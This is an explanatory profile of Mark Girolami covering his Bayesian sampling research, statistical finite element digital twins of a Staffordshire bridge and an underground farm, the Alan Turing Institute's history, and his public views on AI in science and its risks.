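# Mark Girolami on AI for science and the strategy of the Alan Turing Institute

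## Who is Mark Girolami?

Mark Girolami is a British statistician who holds the Sir Kirby Laing Professorship of Civil Engineering at the University of Cambridge. In October 2021 he became the first chief scientist of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for research in artificial intelligence (AI) and data science, and he was its acting chief executive in early 2026. His field is computational statistics, which uses computers to work out what a set of measurements implies about the thing measured, and how uncertain the answer is. He has spoken about AI in public only occasionally, mostly as chief scientist, during years when politicians, funders and staff were arguing over what the institute was for. On 30 November 2026 Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a midterm review had found "positive progress"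 at the institute, which some critics had wanted wound down.

### From IBM to a chair in civil engineering

Girolami studied mechanical engineering at the University of Glasgow and then worked at IBM from 1985 to 1994. There he worked on automating high-volume manufacturing and on using computational fluid dynamics (simulating moving air and liquids) to design electronic systems, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Mark Girolami to lead Cambridge’s Centre for Digital Built Britain* (2019). He told Oliver in *Combining statistics with hard core engineering and applied mathematics*, an interview from about 2018, that he had meant to stay two or three years before taking a doctorate.

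Girolami earned his doctorate at the University of Paisley in 1997. He studied how to use neural networks to separate mixed signals, such as two voices that reach the same microphones, well before later forms of these networks became the dominant AI technique. He held chairs in computing science at Paisley and Glasgow, moved to University College London (UCL) as professor of statistics in 2010, and later took a chair of statistics at Imperial College London. Cambridge elected him to its civil engineering chair in March 2019.

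Girolami corrects people who assume from his title that he is a civil engineer. In March 2023 he told Xandra (2023), in *Thinking Machines and Data-Centric Engineering, with The Alan Turing Institute’s Mark Girolami*, that colleagues introduce him as "the Professor of Civil Engineering who isn't a civil engineer". In the winter of 2021–22 he had told Tomkins, in *The data-centric engineering revolution*, that he works with civil, aeronautical, chemical and marine engineers, but that his own focus is statistics.

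### The Alan Turing Institute

The institute began as a proposal from the government's Council for Science and Technology, which in 2013 recommended a national centre for research on algorithms and data science. George Osborne, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced it in the 2014 Budget with £42 million over five years, according to the government's *Plans for world class research centre in the UK*. Five universities (Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, UCL and Warwick) founded it in 2015 with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), and each university put in £5 million. Its headquarters are in the British Library in London. The institute added AI to its remit in 2017 on a government recommendation, by its own account in The Conversation's *Alan Turing Institute*. Eight more universities joined the following year.

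The institute is legally an independent charity, but most of its money comes from government. Its core grant passes through EPSRC, which is now part of the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Ministers therefore have a good deal of influence over the institute, although they do not formally run it.

Girolami was one of the Alan Turing Institute's founding executive directors, in 2015 and 2016. He then took charge of its programme in data-centric engineering, for which Lloyd's Register Foundation, a charity that supports engineering research and education, had offered £10 million over five years. According to the foundation's notice *ATI director appointed*, his job was to define the programme's main challenges and work with industry on real problems. The programme grew to over 120 research staff and a value of £60 million, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's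 *Professor Mark Girolami*.

Data-centric engineering is engineering in which measured data are central to design, modelling and operation. Girolami did more than anyone to promote the term, but he did not invent it. IPESearch's *Towards data-centric engineering* (2014) reported a review by the foundation with the phrase in its title more than a year before he took over the programme. He told Xandra that the idea is in one sense old, because Victorian engineers ran experiments, took measurements and derived empirical laws from them. The difference now, he says, is that data are plentiful and detailed enough for engineers to follow a structure or a machine continuously while it is in use.

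He gave Oliver an example of why engineers would need a statistician for this. Manufacturers know the properties of rolled stainless steel to close tolerances, but 3D-printed metal parts vary much more, in ways nobody can fully predict, so engineers have to estimate the probability that a part is safe to use. He applies the same reasoning in his own engineering projects, which include bridges and an underground farm.

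Before he became chief scientist in 2021, he also advised the Ministry of Defence on its Defence Science Committee, according to *Mark Girolami*, a University of Cambridge biography that predates the appointment.

### The chief scientist post

The institute created the post of chief scientist in 2021 and chose Girolami through an open external competition, about a week after the government published its first National AI Strategy. The chief scientist would create and deliver the institute's scientific and innovation strategy and be responsible for its approach to ethics and responsible innovation, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Mark Girolami selected as Chief Scientist of The Alan Turing Institute*. Adrian Smith, then the chief executive, expected him to be "a key public face of the Institute".

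When he was appointed, Girolami said that the institute would provide "a model of how safe and ethical data science and AI" can bring lasting benefits to society and the economy. He was more concrete a few months later, when Tomkins asked him about ethics. He said engineers have to consider ethical questions from the very start, alongside the technical ones, and gave the example of a footbridge in Amsterdam that his colleagues had fitted with sensors. The sensors could show how people use the bridge, but people may not want a video of themselves crossing it, and it is unclear who would own the data.

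### Bayesian inference and the need for samples

Most of Girolami's technical work belongs to Bayesian inference, which means updating a probability distribution over unknown quantities when data arrive. Suppose an engineer wants to know the stiffness of a beam in a bridge. She starts with a distribution over the values she finds plausible, the prior. Sensors then record how far the beam bends under a train, and a physical model gives the probability of those readings for each possible stiffness. She multiplies the two and rescales the result so that the total probability is one. This gives the posterior distribution:

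$$p(\theta \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{\int p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the unknown quantities and $y$ for the data. The result is a range of values, each with a probability, so the engineer can use them to calculate, for instance, the chance that the beam is weaker than a safety limit.

The integral in the denominator is hard to compute. With one unknown, a computer can add up the values on a grid, but with 25 unknowns and only ten grid values for each, it would need $10^{25}$ evaluations. Statisticians draw samples from the posterior instead. Given a few thousand draws, the share that falls below the safety limit is a good estimate of the probability that the true value is below it.

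Markov chain Monte Carlo is the standard way to get such draws without knowing the integral. In its simplest form, the algorithm proposes a random step from the current point. It always accepts a move to a more probable point, and accepts a move to a less probable one with a probability equal to the ratio of the two densities. The unknown integral cancels out of that ratio. In the long run, the chain spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

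The long run can be very long when two parameters can't be distinguished from the data, because the posterior then forms a long, narrow ridge. *Discussion of "Riemann manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods"* (Bornn, Cornebise and Peters, 2010) studies Girolami's sampler on a weakly identifiable model with such a ridge. Large steps usually fall off the ridge, and the algorithm rejects them. Steps small enough to stay on it make slow progress, since the number of steps a random walk needs grows roughly with the square of the distance, so a ridge 100 times as long as it is wide takes some 10,000 steps from end to end.

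### Riemann manifold Monte Carlo

Physicists had found a partial remedy in 1987, called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It treats the current point as a particle on a surface that is lower where probability is higher. The algorithm gives the particle a random momentum, simulates its motion and proposes the point where it ends up, which can be far away. The user has to supply a "mass matrix" that sets how readily the particle moves in each direction. A good choice depends on the shape of the distribution, which the user is still trying to find out, so in practice users tuned the matrix by hand using trial runs.

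Girolami and Calderhead (2011), in *Riemann manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods*, replaced the fixed mass matrix with a matrix $G(\theta)$ that depends on where the particle is. The particle's total energy, the Hamiltonian, becomes

$$H(\theta, p) = -\mathcal{L}(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\{(2\pi)^D\,|G(\theta)|\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,p^{\mathsf T} G(\theta)^{-1} p$$

where $p$ is the momentum and $D$ the number of unknowns. The first term is the potential energy, minus the logarithm of the target density, and it pulls the particle towards probable values. The last is the kinetic energy, in which $G(\theta)$ plays the part of the mass. The middle term is a correction. The algorithm draws the momentum from a normal distribution with covariance $G(\theta)$, whose normalising factor now changes from place to place, and without the correction the samples would come from the wrong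 distribution.

Girolami and his co-author set $G(\theta)$ to the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the data distinguish neighbouring parameter values, plus a term for the prior. $G(\theta)$ is large in directions where a small change in the parameters changes the probability a lot. In geometry, a matrix of this kind is a metric, a local rule for measuring distance, and a space with such a rule at every point is a Riemann manifold.

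On a ridge with a spread of 100 in one direction and 1 in the other, a simulation with equal masses has to use time steps short enough for the narrow direction, and the particle needs a hundred or more of them to travel the length. With the metric, the particle is heavy across the ridge and light along it. Its typical speed is 1 across and 100 along, so it covers both directions in the same few steps.

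Letting the matrix depend on position helps when the shape of the distribution changes from place to place, but on a straight ridge of constant width a well-chosen fixed matrix would do equally well. Girolami and Calderhead illustrate this with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a normal distribution, for which the squared distance between neighbouring distributions is proportional to $(\delta\mu^2 + 2\delta\sigma^2)/\sigma^2$. Moving the mean by 1 changes the distribution very little when $\sigma$ is 40 and a lot when $\sigma$ is 2, so no single step length suits both regions. They tested this on a simpler related method, the Langevin sampler, which takes one gradient-guided step at a time. Starting from $\sigma = 2$, the sampler badly overshot with a fixed metric and converged efficiently with the local one.

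All this costs computing time. Inverting $G(\theta)$ takes a number of operations that grows, in the worst case, with the cube of the number of unknowns. The method also needs the derivatives of $G$ with respect to every parameter, and because $G$ changes as the particle moves, each simulated step requires solving equations by repeated approximation, typically in five or six rounds. Girolami and Calderhead concluded that for logistic regression, a standard model of yes-or-no outcomes, a position-dependent metric becomes infeasible above about 100 explanatory variables. Their timings against ordinary Hamiltonian Monte Carlo are mixed:

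| Problem | Ordinary method, seconds per independent sample | With the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 15 coefficients | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| Logistic regression, 25 coefficients | 0.037 | 0.052 |
| Volatility model, 2,000 hidden values | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| FitzHugh–Nagumo differential equations, 3 parameters | 0.23 | 0.083 |

The ordinary method performs better on the larger regression, but the comparison somewhat favors it because the regression timings leave out the exploratory runs needed to tune it. In the volatility model, the metric is mostly zeros, so inverting it takes little computation even with 2,000 unknowns.

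The most striking figure in the paper comes from a spatial model with 4,096 unknowns, where the new method took 1.5 seconds per independent sample and a Langevin sampler took more than two hours. However, this comparison was not with ordinary Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and the metric in this problem was constant. The result is good evidence for deriving the mass matrix from the geometry of the model, but little evidence about the benefit of adapting it at every point.

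Some statisticians had doubts of this kind from the start. Girolami and Calderhead presented the paper to the Royal Statistical Society on 13 October 2010. In *Discussions on "Riemann manifold Langevin and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo methods"*, Barthelmé, Beffy and colleagues (2010) called the general Langevin version "a beautiful mathematical device" but said its gain in performance was not immediately apparent. They suggested methods that need less computation because they estimate curvature from the gradients at earlier steps. Girolami and Calderhead's own results partly support these doubts. On the larger regression, a simplified Langevin sampler that ignores changes in curvature was nearly six times as fast per independent sample as the full version.

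The paper drew more contributed discussions than any other in the society's history, and Girolami told Oliver it was the article he was most proud of. By 2019 researchers were using the methods to quantify uncertainty in models of the whole heart, turbulent combustion and the condition of structures, according to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics.

Someone with this training would probably approach an AI system as a statistical model, and ask what data went into it and how far its answers can be trusted when conditions change. This is an inference from his career, but it fits well with his 2023 remark to Xandra that systems like ChatGPT are "in essence big statistical models".

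## How do digital twins work, and what does Girolami claim for them?

A digital twin is a computer model of a particular physical thing, such as a bridge, an aircraft, a farm or a patient. Engineers keep the model up to date with data from the thing and use it to make decisions about the thing. Girolami has made broad claims for digital twins. In an undated podcast interview from his time as chief scientist, he said, "There isn't any area that isn't being touched by digital twins", according to CSIC, a Cambridge research centre for smart infrastructure where he was academic director. The studies he and his colleagues published on two of his favourite examples support narrower claims.

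### The loop

Kapteyn, Pretorius and Willcox (2020), in *A Probabilistic Graphical Model Foundation for Enabling Predictive Digital Twins at Scale*, treat the physical thing and its twin as two systems that change together over time. Their example is a drone that may suffer damage in flight. The twin works in a loop:

1. Sensors on the drone measure how its structure responds to loads.
2. Software uses the readings to update the twin's estimate of the drone's condition, such as a loss of stiffness.
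3. The updated model predicts how the structure would behave in the manoeuvres ahead.
4. The drone carries on as planned or switches to gentler manoeuvres, and the sensors measure again.

An ordinary simulation usually omits the first step and stops at the third. An engineer who simulates a new bridge uses the dimensions and loads in the design, so the result applies to every bridge built to that design. A digital twin models a single object. Two drones from the same production line differ slightly in their materials, so their twins have different parameters, which drift further apart as the drones age.

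The twin represents only some aspects of its object. Kapteyn and colleagues distinguish the physical state, which covers every conceivable variation in the structure, from the digital state, a short list of parameters chosen because they matter for the decision at hand. If no parameter covers a certain kind of damage, the twin cannot represent that damage directly.

### The statistical finite element method

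For structures, the model inside the twin is usually a finite element model. This divides a beam or a deck into thousands of small pieces, writes down how forces balance in each, and solves all the equations together. Engineers have designed structures this way for decades, but the answer is a single set of numbers with no statement of how far to trust it. Girolami, Febrianto and colleagues (2019), in *The statistical finite element method (statFEM) for coherent synthesis of observation data*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2021, proposed a way to combine such a model with sensor data and give the uncertainty of the result. They start from this equation, which adapts an approach that the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan published in 2001:

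$$y = \rho P u + d + e$$

- $y$ is the list of sensor readings.
- $u$ is the finite element solution, for example the displacement at every point of the mesh. It is uncertain because the loads or material properties are uncertain.
- $P$ converts that solution into what the sensors measure, at the places where they sit.
- $\rho$ is a scale factor, which corrects a model that is too high or too low throughout.
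- $d$ is the model error, the part of the real response that the scaled model misses.
- $e$ is sensor noise.

The term $d$ accounts for errors in the model itself. Without it, the calculation would have to attribute every disagreement between the model and the data to noisy sensors or wrong inputs. Girolami and colleagues assume that $d$ averages zero and that its values at neighbouring points are similar.

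Bayesian inference then combines the parts. The finite element model supplies the prior distribution for $u$, and the sensor readings update it. If every term has a normal distribution, the posterior is normal too, and a computer can calculate it directly without drawing samples.

An invented example with one number shows the arithmetic. Suppose the model predicts that a beam will sag 10 mm under a train, with a standard deviation of 2 mm, and a sensor reads 13 mm. Let the model error and the sensor noise each have a standard deviation of 1 mm, and set $\rho = 1$. The variance of the prediction is 4. The model error and the noise both stand between the prediction and the reading, so their variances add up to 2. The updated estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance:

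$$\frac{10/4 + 13/2}{1/4 + 1/2} = 12 \text{ mm}$$

Its variance is $1/(1/4 + 1/2) = 1.33$, so its standard deviation is about 1.15 mm. The estimate lies closer to the sensor reading because the sensor is the more precise of the two, even after allowing for model error.

This estimate is strictly for the model's part of the deflection, $u$. To estimate the real deflection, Girolami and colleagues add the variance of the model error, which raises the standard deviation to 1.53 mm. This is cautious, because the same reading also gives some information about the model error. Using the reading to estimate both $u$ and the model error would give a real deflection of 12.5 mm with a standard deviation of 0.91 mm.

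In a real structure $u$ has thousands of components, and the prior describes how they vary together. A reading at one point therefore shifts the estimate at others, including points with no sensor. The scale factor and the size of the model error are also unknown, and Girolami and colleagues estimate them from the data with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling technique that Girolami tried to speed up in much of his earlier work. Model error can be hard to separate from noise using the data alone, because the update depends only on the sum of the two, so the method also needs some prior knowledge.

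Girolami and colleagues tested this approach on simple equations with artificial data, so they knew the true answer. A single set of readings improved the estimate considerably. With more sensors and repeated readings, the estimate converged on the true answer, although the uncertainty remained somewhat inaccurate near the edges, where the assumed form of the model error did not fit.

Papandreou, Cockayne and colleagues, including Girolami, later proved in *Theoretical Guarantees for the Statistical Finite Element Method* (2021) that, as the mesh gets finer, the method's answers approach the ideal ones at the same rate as ordinary finite element solutions. This guarantees the computation, but it does not show that anyone has described the model error of a given bridge correctly. The size of finite element models, which can have several hundred thousand unknowns, is another difficulty. *Stochastic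 PDE representation of random fields for large-scale Gaussian process regression* (2023) extends the method to large models.

*Error analysis for a statistical finite element method* (2022) states that the method does not try to infer the parameters of the finite element model. The method can show that a beam bends more than the model predicts, but finding out whether corrosion or a loose connection is responsible takes a further step, such as comparing several models that each contain a different fault.

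### The Staffordshire railway bridge

Girolami's main example from infrastructure is a railway bridge in Staffordshire. In March 2023 he told Xandra that Network Rail, which owns Britain's railway infrastructure, had embedded about 180 fibre-optic sensors in the concrete during construction. He said the bridge "is monitored continuously, it is controlled continuously", all remotely. If a fault were leading towards structural failure, he said, "we can see that long before that critical point happens".

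*Digital twinning of self-sensing structures using the statistical finite element method* (Febrianto, Butler and colleagues, 2021) describes what the researchers, including Girolami, had done by then. The bridge is 27 metres long, carries two lines of passenger trains and dates from 2016. It had 108 strain sensors, all on the steel beams. Girolami may have been counting other sensors that this study did not use. Each strain sensor is a tiny grating inside a glass fibre that reflects one wavelength of light, and the wavelength shifts when the steel stretches.

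Febrianto and colleagues modelled the bridge with 4,600 elements and studied one four-carriage train, which crossed in under three seconds. They used 501 readings from each of the 40 sensors on one main beam. The typical model error was about 4 microstrain (millionths of the original length), while sensor noise was about 1. The model was therefore a bigger source of error than the sensors, which is a good reason to include $d$. Among other simplifications, the model treated all the joints between the main and cross beams as rigid, but in the real bridge every second joint is closer to a hinge.

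The update moved the predicted strains much closer to the measured ones. Using 10 sensors instead of 40 changed the estimated strains very little, which matters because sensors are expensive to install. The scale factor was less stable, at 0.95 with 10 sensors and 0.87 with 40, a gap more than ten times the stated standard deviation of either figure. One likely reason is that the calculation treats 501 readings from a single train as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

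In the hardest test, Febrianto and colleagues hid the 40 sensors on the other main beam and predicted their readings using only data from the first beam. The predictions mostly fell between the original model's and the real measurements, which is a real but small improvement, and the range of uncertainty hardly narrowed. The estimated model error also varied over such short distances (about 0.4 metres) that the error at one sensor is almost no help in estimating the error at the next, a metre away.

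Girolami's spoken account goes well beyond this. Febrianto and colleagues report that the team monitored the finished bridge "sporadically for two years", collecting data from more than 130 trains, and say the work could lead to continuous real-time monitoring. Monitoring may have become continuous by 2023. But the study did not involve controlling the bridge, and it did not test early warning of failure, since the bridge was new and sound. Febrianto and colleagues suggest that engineers could detect damage by comparing models with different simulated faults, but leave that for later.

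In the podcast, Girolami gave a better example of data changing a decision. Network Rail thought it might have to replace a Victorian viaduct in Leeds, but CSIC's long-term monitoring indicated that the structure was sound, and it stayed in service. However, CSIC describes this work as monitoring and does not mention a digital twin. The researchers did build a twin of the 3D-printed footbridge in Amsterdam, and they use it to try out loads and temperature rises.

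### The farm under Clapham

The second case is Growing Underground, a farm that grew herbs and salad under LED lights in 1940s air-raid shelters 33 metres below Clapham, south London. Girolami told Xandra that his group had built a digital twin of the farm that indicated the best growing conditions, and that "we were able to increase yield by many percentage points".

In *Digital twin of an urban-integrated hydroponic farm* (2020), Jans-Singh, Leeming, Girolami and colleagues tracked 89 variables with 25 sensors and handwritten or typed records. The farm grew 12 times as much per square metre as an ordinary greenhouse and used four times as much energy, so temperature control was very valuable. Nearly all the heat came from the lights.

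The twin's main job was to forecast the temperature, so that staff could adjust the fans, heaters or lights in time. Jans-Singh and colleagues tested it on 24 days in 2018. For the 12 hours after 4 pm, typical errors were:

| Forecast | Error, °C |
|---|---|
| Same as the previous day | 1.00 |
| Standard seasonal model | 0.97 |
| Twin's model, assuming the usual lighting hours | 0.87 |
| Twin's model, given the actual lighting hours | 0.72 |

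The last figure relies on the actual lighting hours, which nobody knows in advance unless the staff have planned them. The fair comparison is therefore 0.87 against 1.00, a useful but not dramatic improvement. In the morning forecasts, the standard model did slightly better than the twin's model.

The evidence on crops is more suggestive. The records showed which crops did well in which part of the tunnel, so growers could move them. Salad rocket in the middle of the farm grew at its average rate in 2017 and did 40% better than average in 2018, when more of it was grown there. Red mustard did 20% better than average after growers moved it to the warm back of the farm. But there was no comparison group, and the back of the farm was a new extension with stronger lights (40 watts against 30), so warmth may not fully explain the result.

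EECi's *Digital Twin of Growing Underground*, an undated page by the Cambridge group that worked on the project, gives an average rise in "yield efficiency" of 57% over five years for the whole farm. Future Care Capital, a charity, reported that the farm's yields had risen by 24%. Both figures are consistent with Girolami's "many percentage points", but neither isolates the effect of the twin. EECi credits the farm's own growing methods together with regular data analysis, and describes the twin as a prototype still under development. The growers were also learning a new trade during those years. Girolami's figure is therefore plausible, but the cause he gives for it is not established.

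He also described the twin as a way to control the growing conditions. Jans-Singh and colleagues say explicitly that it would not operate any equipment. It advised people, who then adjusted the controls themselves, which still counts as a loop.

Girolami spoke of the farm in the present tense in an interview published on 23 March 2023. On 28 April, the members of Zero Carbon Farms, the company behind it, voted to wind the company up, according to The Gazette's *Resolutions for Winding-up* (2023). The company's failure is weak evidence against the twin. City AM's *Mahmud Kamani-backed vertical farm collapses after failing to find a buyer* lists several other indoor farming companies that failed in Britain, Europe and the United States, and attributes the trouble to competition from subsidised, low-margin conventional farms, which a better temperature forecast would not have changed.

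### Why twins are still made by hand

Each project took years of specialist work on a single site. Even the farm's best-connected sensors had no data for about 8% of the time, and the carbon dioxide sensors drifted until their readings were unreliable. The farm had no light sensors, so the researchers used the electricity meter to work out when the lights had been on. Little of this work would carry over to another farm, let alone to a bridge.

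In 2021 Girolami, Steven Niederer, Michael Sacks and Karen Willcox argued in *Scaling digital twins from the artisanal to the industrial* that existing twins are mostly bespoke, which makes them hard to reproduce in large numbers. Willcox had made the same point with Kapteyn and Pretorius the year before, and they proposed describing every twin with the same six quantities (the physical state, the digital state, the data, the control inputs, the predictions and the reward for a good outcome) and the same rules for how those quantities affect each other. A company with a thousand drones could then share one set of models across the fleet and keep only a short list of parameters for each drone.

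This would probably work best for products that come off a production line. Most bridges and tunnels are one of a kind, so someone would still have to build a new model for each and decide where the sensors go.

### Can data show that a twin is right?

Routine use also requires a routine way to check twins. Practitioners usually compare the twin's output with the real object. Gunasekaran and Haverkort (2025), in *Verification of Digital Twins using Classical & Statistical Model Checking*, cite an interview study in which 13 of 19 practitioners did this.

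In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, first circulated in 2023, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2026) argue that such comparisons can mislead. People use twins to decide what to do, so a twin must correctly predict what would happen under each possible action. Records of what did happen cannot in general show whether it does, because somebody chose the actions, often for reasons the records leave out.

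Their example is sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which doctors treat with fluids and with drugs that raise blood pressure. If doctors give the highest doses to the patients who look worst, judging partly by signs nobody writes down, the records will show poor outcomes after high doses even if high doses help. A twin that was right about the drug's effect would then fit the records worse than a twin that was wrong about it. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, because they would contain the same hidden selection.

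The data can still prove some twins wrong. Suppose 60% of a group of patients received a certain dose, and their heart rate afterwards averaged 90. Nobody knows how the other 40% would have responded, but assume their average would have been between 60 and 120. If everyone had received the dose, the overall average would have been between $0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 60 = 78$ and $0.6 \times 90 + 0.4 \times 120 = 102$. A twin that predicts 110 is therefore wrong, whatever the doctors' reasons for choosing who got the dose, while the data don't rule out a twin that predicts 95, though it could still be wrong.

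Cornish and colleagues applied a refined version of this reasoning to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using the records of 11,677 sepsis patients in intensive care. They tested 1,442 hypotheses and found errors in how Pulse simulated 10 physiological quantities. For example, it consistently put skin temperature too low and blood sodium too high. They also found that naive comparison with the records could mislead. The simulated bicarbonate levels were closer to the records in one group of patients than in another, yet the test showed the simulator was wrong only in the first group.

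The farm has a milder form of this problem. Staff ran the extraction fans slowly in cold weather and at full power in hot weather, so Jans-Singh and colleagues could not cleanly separate the effect of the fans from that of the weather. But the outside temperature was recorded. The farm could also have varied the fan speed at random for a few weeks, at some risk to the salad crop, whereas a hospital often cannot run such an experiment.

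Hidden selection is less of a problem for a bridge. Cornish and colleagues show that it cannot distort the data if the recorded history and the action taken fully determine each outcome, and they accept that this assumption can be reasonable in some engineering settings. The load on a steel beam largely determines the strain in it, and trains cross according to the timetable, whatever condition the beam is in. Comparing the twin with the sensors is therefore a fairly good test for everyday questions about how the Staffordshire bridge responds to passenger trains.

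The objection becomes somewhat stronger again as a bridge ages. Cracks and corrosion can change the bridge's response without appearing in any record, and engineers who suspect a weakness may slow trains or ban heavy ones, so the data would make a weak bridge look better than it is. Known physics helps because it limits how a damaged beam can behave, even where there are no data. However, the statistical finite element method estimates model error from readings taken in ordinary service, and a bridge close to failure may depart from the model in ways those readings never showed.

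## What does Girolami say about AI in science and about its dangers?

Girolami uses the term AI broadly enough to cover digital twins, which are his main example of AI in use. In November 2021, a month after he became chief scientist, he told the IET, Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, that AI is "very much an umbrella term" for technologies with "data, computing and algorithms" at their core. He contrasted this with the approach of people who cross over into philosophy and neuroscience and are "solving intelligence". He did not name anyone, but the phrase is best known as the stated aim of DeepMind, the London company that Google owns.

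Under his definition, a system can count as AI without understanding, goals or independence. The definition also shapes his account of why AI took off. In *‘Sitting on data is like sitting on an oilfield’* (2021), a longer version of the interview, he said that algorithms that "plodded along" 30 years ago can now make decisions at "almost super-human performance levels", thanks to more data and faster computers. That is largely true of the neural networks he studied for his doctorate in the 1990s. But it understates the role of new algorithms, since ChatGPT depends on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

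In 2021 Girolami thought the main difficulties were social. "The technology is the easy part", he said in *The Future Role Of AI And The UK National AI Strategy*. He said the hard parts were governance, law, ethics and politics, and that all undergraduates should study them. In 2022 he added a more technical worry in *Tomorrow, Today 3*, a video by the consulting company Accenture. He said that AI systems have "emergent properties" when people connect them to each other, and that researchers do not yet know what these properties are. An emergent property belongs to a whole system rather than to any of its parts, as when a traffic jam forms although every driver wants to keep moving.

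### Machines that "don't think"

Girolami's fullest statement on AI is his interview with Xandra, which the investment firm Two Sigma Ventures published on 23 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT's release. Xandra began with Alan Turing's 1950 paper and the idea of "machines that think". Girolami replied that "the machines that we work with don't think" and "we don't have intelligent machines", only very powerful computers. He described ChatGPT and GPT-3 as very large models of language, with parameters estimated from "pretty much the whole of the Internet".

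In statistical terms, a language model gives a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each word or piece of a word), given the words before it. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

$$p(w_1,\dots,w_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$, of which GPT-3 has 175 billion, until the model gives high probability to the text it was shown. A Bayesian statistician would notice that standard training produces a single setting of $\theta$, with no posterior distribution to show how uncertain that setting is. They would also notice that the model's probabilities are for the next word, not for whether a statement is true, so it can be fluent, confident and wrong. Girolami also pointed out that much of ChatGPT's quality comes from a further stage in which people helped to tune it.

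Girolami's description of how the models work is accurate, but it does not establish that they don't think. He would also need to show that no statistical model can think, and he did not argue for that. Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of behaviour, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. Someone who shares Turing's approach could accept everything Girolami said about parameters and still disagree with his conclusion.

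Later models have sharpened the disagreement without settling it. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026). The model found something no mathematician had written down, so Girolami's 2023 phrase "learning the regularities of some sort of language" now sounds too modest for the result, though it may still fairly describe much of the training. Whether the model was thinking depends on whether thinking requires more than solving such problems, such as conscious experience, and a proof is no evidence about that.

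### AI as a tool for discovery

Girolami's example of AI in science was AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the folded shape of a protein. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. Finding the shape by experiment is slow, while AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain. Girolami said such tools help scientists who study the origins of disease, and he expected "a supercharging" of some kinds of discovery.

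He was more cautious about naming other uses. He thought the new AI systems, like personal computers, the internet and the iPhone, would lead to things that "we just didn't really expect", so people should be "watching and waiting". His one example of everyday use was a former doctoral student of his, by then a professor, who had ChatGPT write the boilerplate in a grant application and used the time saved to work on the argument for the research. Girolami compared this to the arrival of calculators, which let schools spend less time on mental arithmetic. His comment "I am not concerned about it" was about education, not AI in general.

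AlphaFold fits his view that data are central, but it also shows how much the supercharging can depend on data that took decades to collect. The UK government's *AI for Science Strategy*, published on 20 November 2025, explains that DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, an open archive founded in 1971. By 2020 researchers had submitted 172,816 structures found by experiment. The AlphaFold database now holds predictions for more than 200 million proteins. According to the strategy, materials science, fluid dynamics and neuroscience have no equivalent of AlphaFold because they lack a comparable archive. The Erdős result suggests that the argument applies less to mathematics, where researchers can check a proof without measurements.

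The strategy directs up to £137 million to AI for science, the use of AI to make or speed up discoveries. It concentrates on engineering biology, fusion energy, materials, medical research and quantum technologies. The government generally prefers creating new datasets to tidying up old ones, and it wants more laboratories in which AI chooses the experiments and robots carry them out. A robotic chemist in Liverpool had already run 688 experiments in eight days and found a new catalyst. The first of several planned "missions" is to be able, by 2030, to develop trial-ready drugs within 100 days. The government also promises research into how AI affects the integrity of science, since the tools "can hallucinate or make errors".

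Girolami has no recorded role in any of this. The strategy does not name him and mentions the Alan Turing Institute only in a footnote, as co-author of a 2023 review of the computing facilities that AI research needs.

The Alan Turing Institute held a conference on AI for science at the Royal Society in London on 31 March 2026. Its Fundamental Research team hosted the event, with sessions planned on fusion, weather, materials, trustworthy AI and AI as an "autonomous researcher", according to the institute's *Turing AI for Science*. AIhub's *AI for science* (2026) reported that the speakers included Anna Scaife on astronomy, Aron Walsh on materials and Scott Hosking on climate. Girolami was the institute's acting chief executive in early 2026, but he does not appear to have spoken there, and there is no sign that he shaped the programme.

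### The dangers he named

When Xandra asked about risks, Girolami first said that scientists "like myself" who develop AI algorithms "are not entirely clear as to how they work", and therefore do not know how they might fail. In 2021, by contrast, he had said that the technology was the easy part. The arrival of ChatGPT may explain the difference, or he may have been thinking of simpler systems in 2021.

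He also said that developers had trained large language models on "a huge scrape of the global internet", so nobody was sure what was in the data or what prejudices the models had absorbed. He wanted researchers to understand these biases and "engineer them out".

His next concern was robustness, a system's ability to keep working acceptably when its inputs or operating conditions change. A small disturbance, he said, could turn an AI tool that gives sensible answers into one that is "wildly weird and of course, potentially dangerous". He gave no example, but simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a program classifies a photograph by adding up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by +1 or −1. If camera noise randomly moves each pixel up or down by 0.01, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by about 1. If every pixel instead moves by 0.01 in whichever direction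 raises the total, it rises by 100. An engineer who tested the program with random noise would almost certainly miss the second case. Real networks are far more complicated, but they also add up thousands of inputs and can fail in the same way.

He also saw a big risk in researchers putting the tools "into the hands of policy makers and governments" before anyone knew how they would fail. He wanted scientists to work closely with government on the opportunities and the dangers. He thought entrepreneurs and businesses ran a greater risk than ordinary users, because a whole company might depend on a tool with unknown faults.

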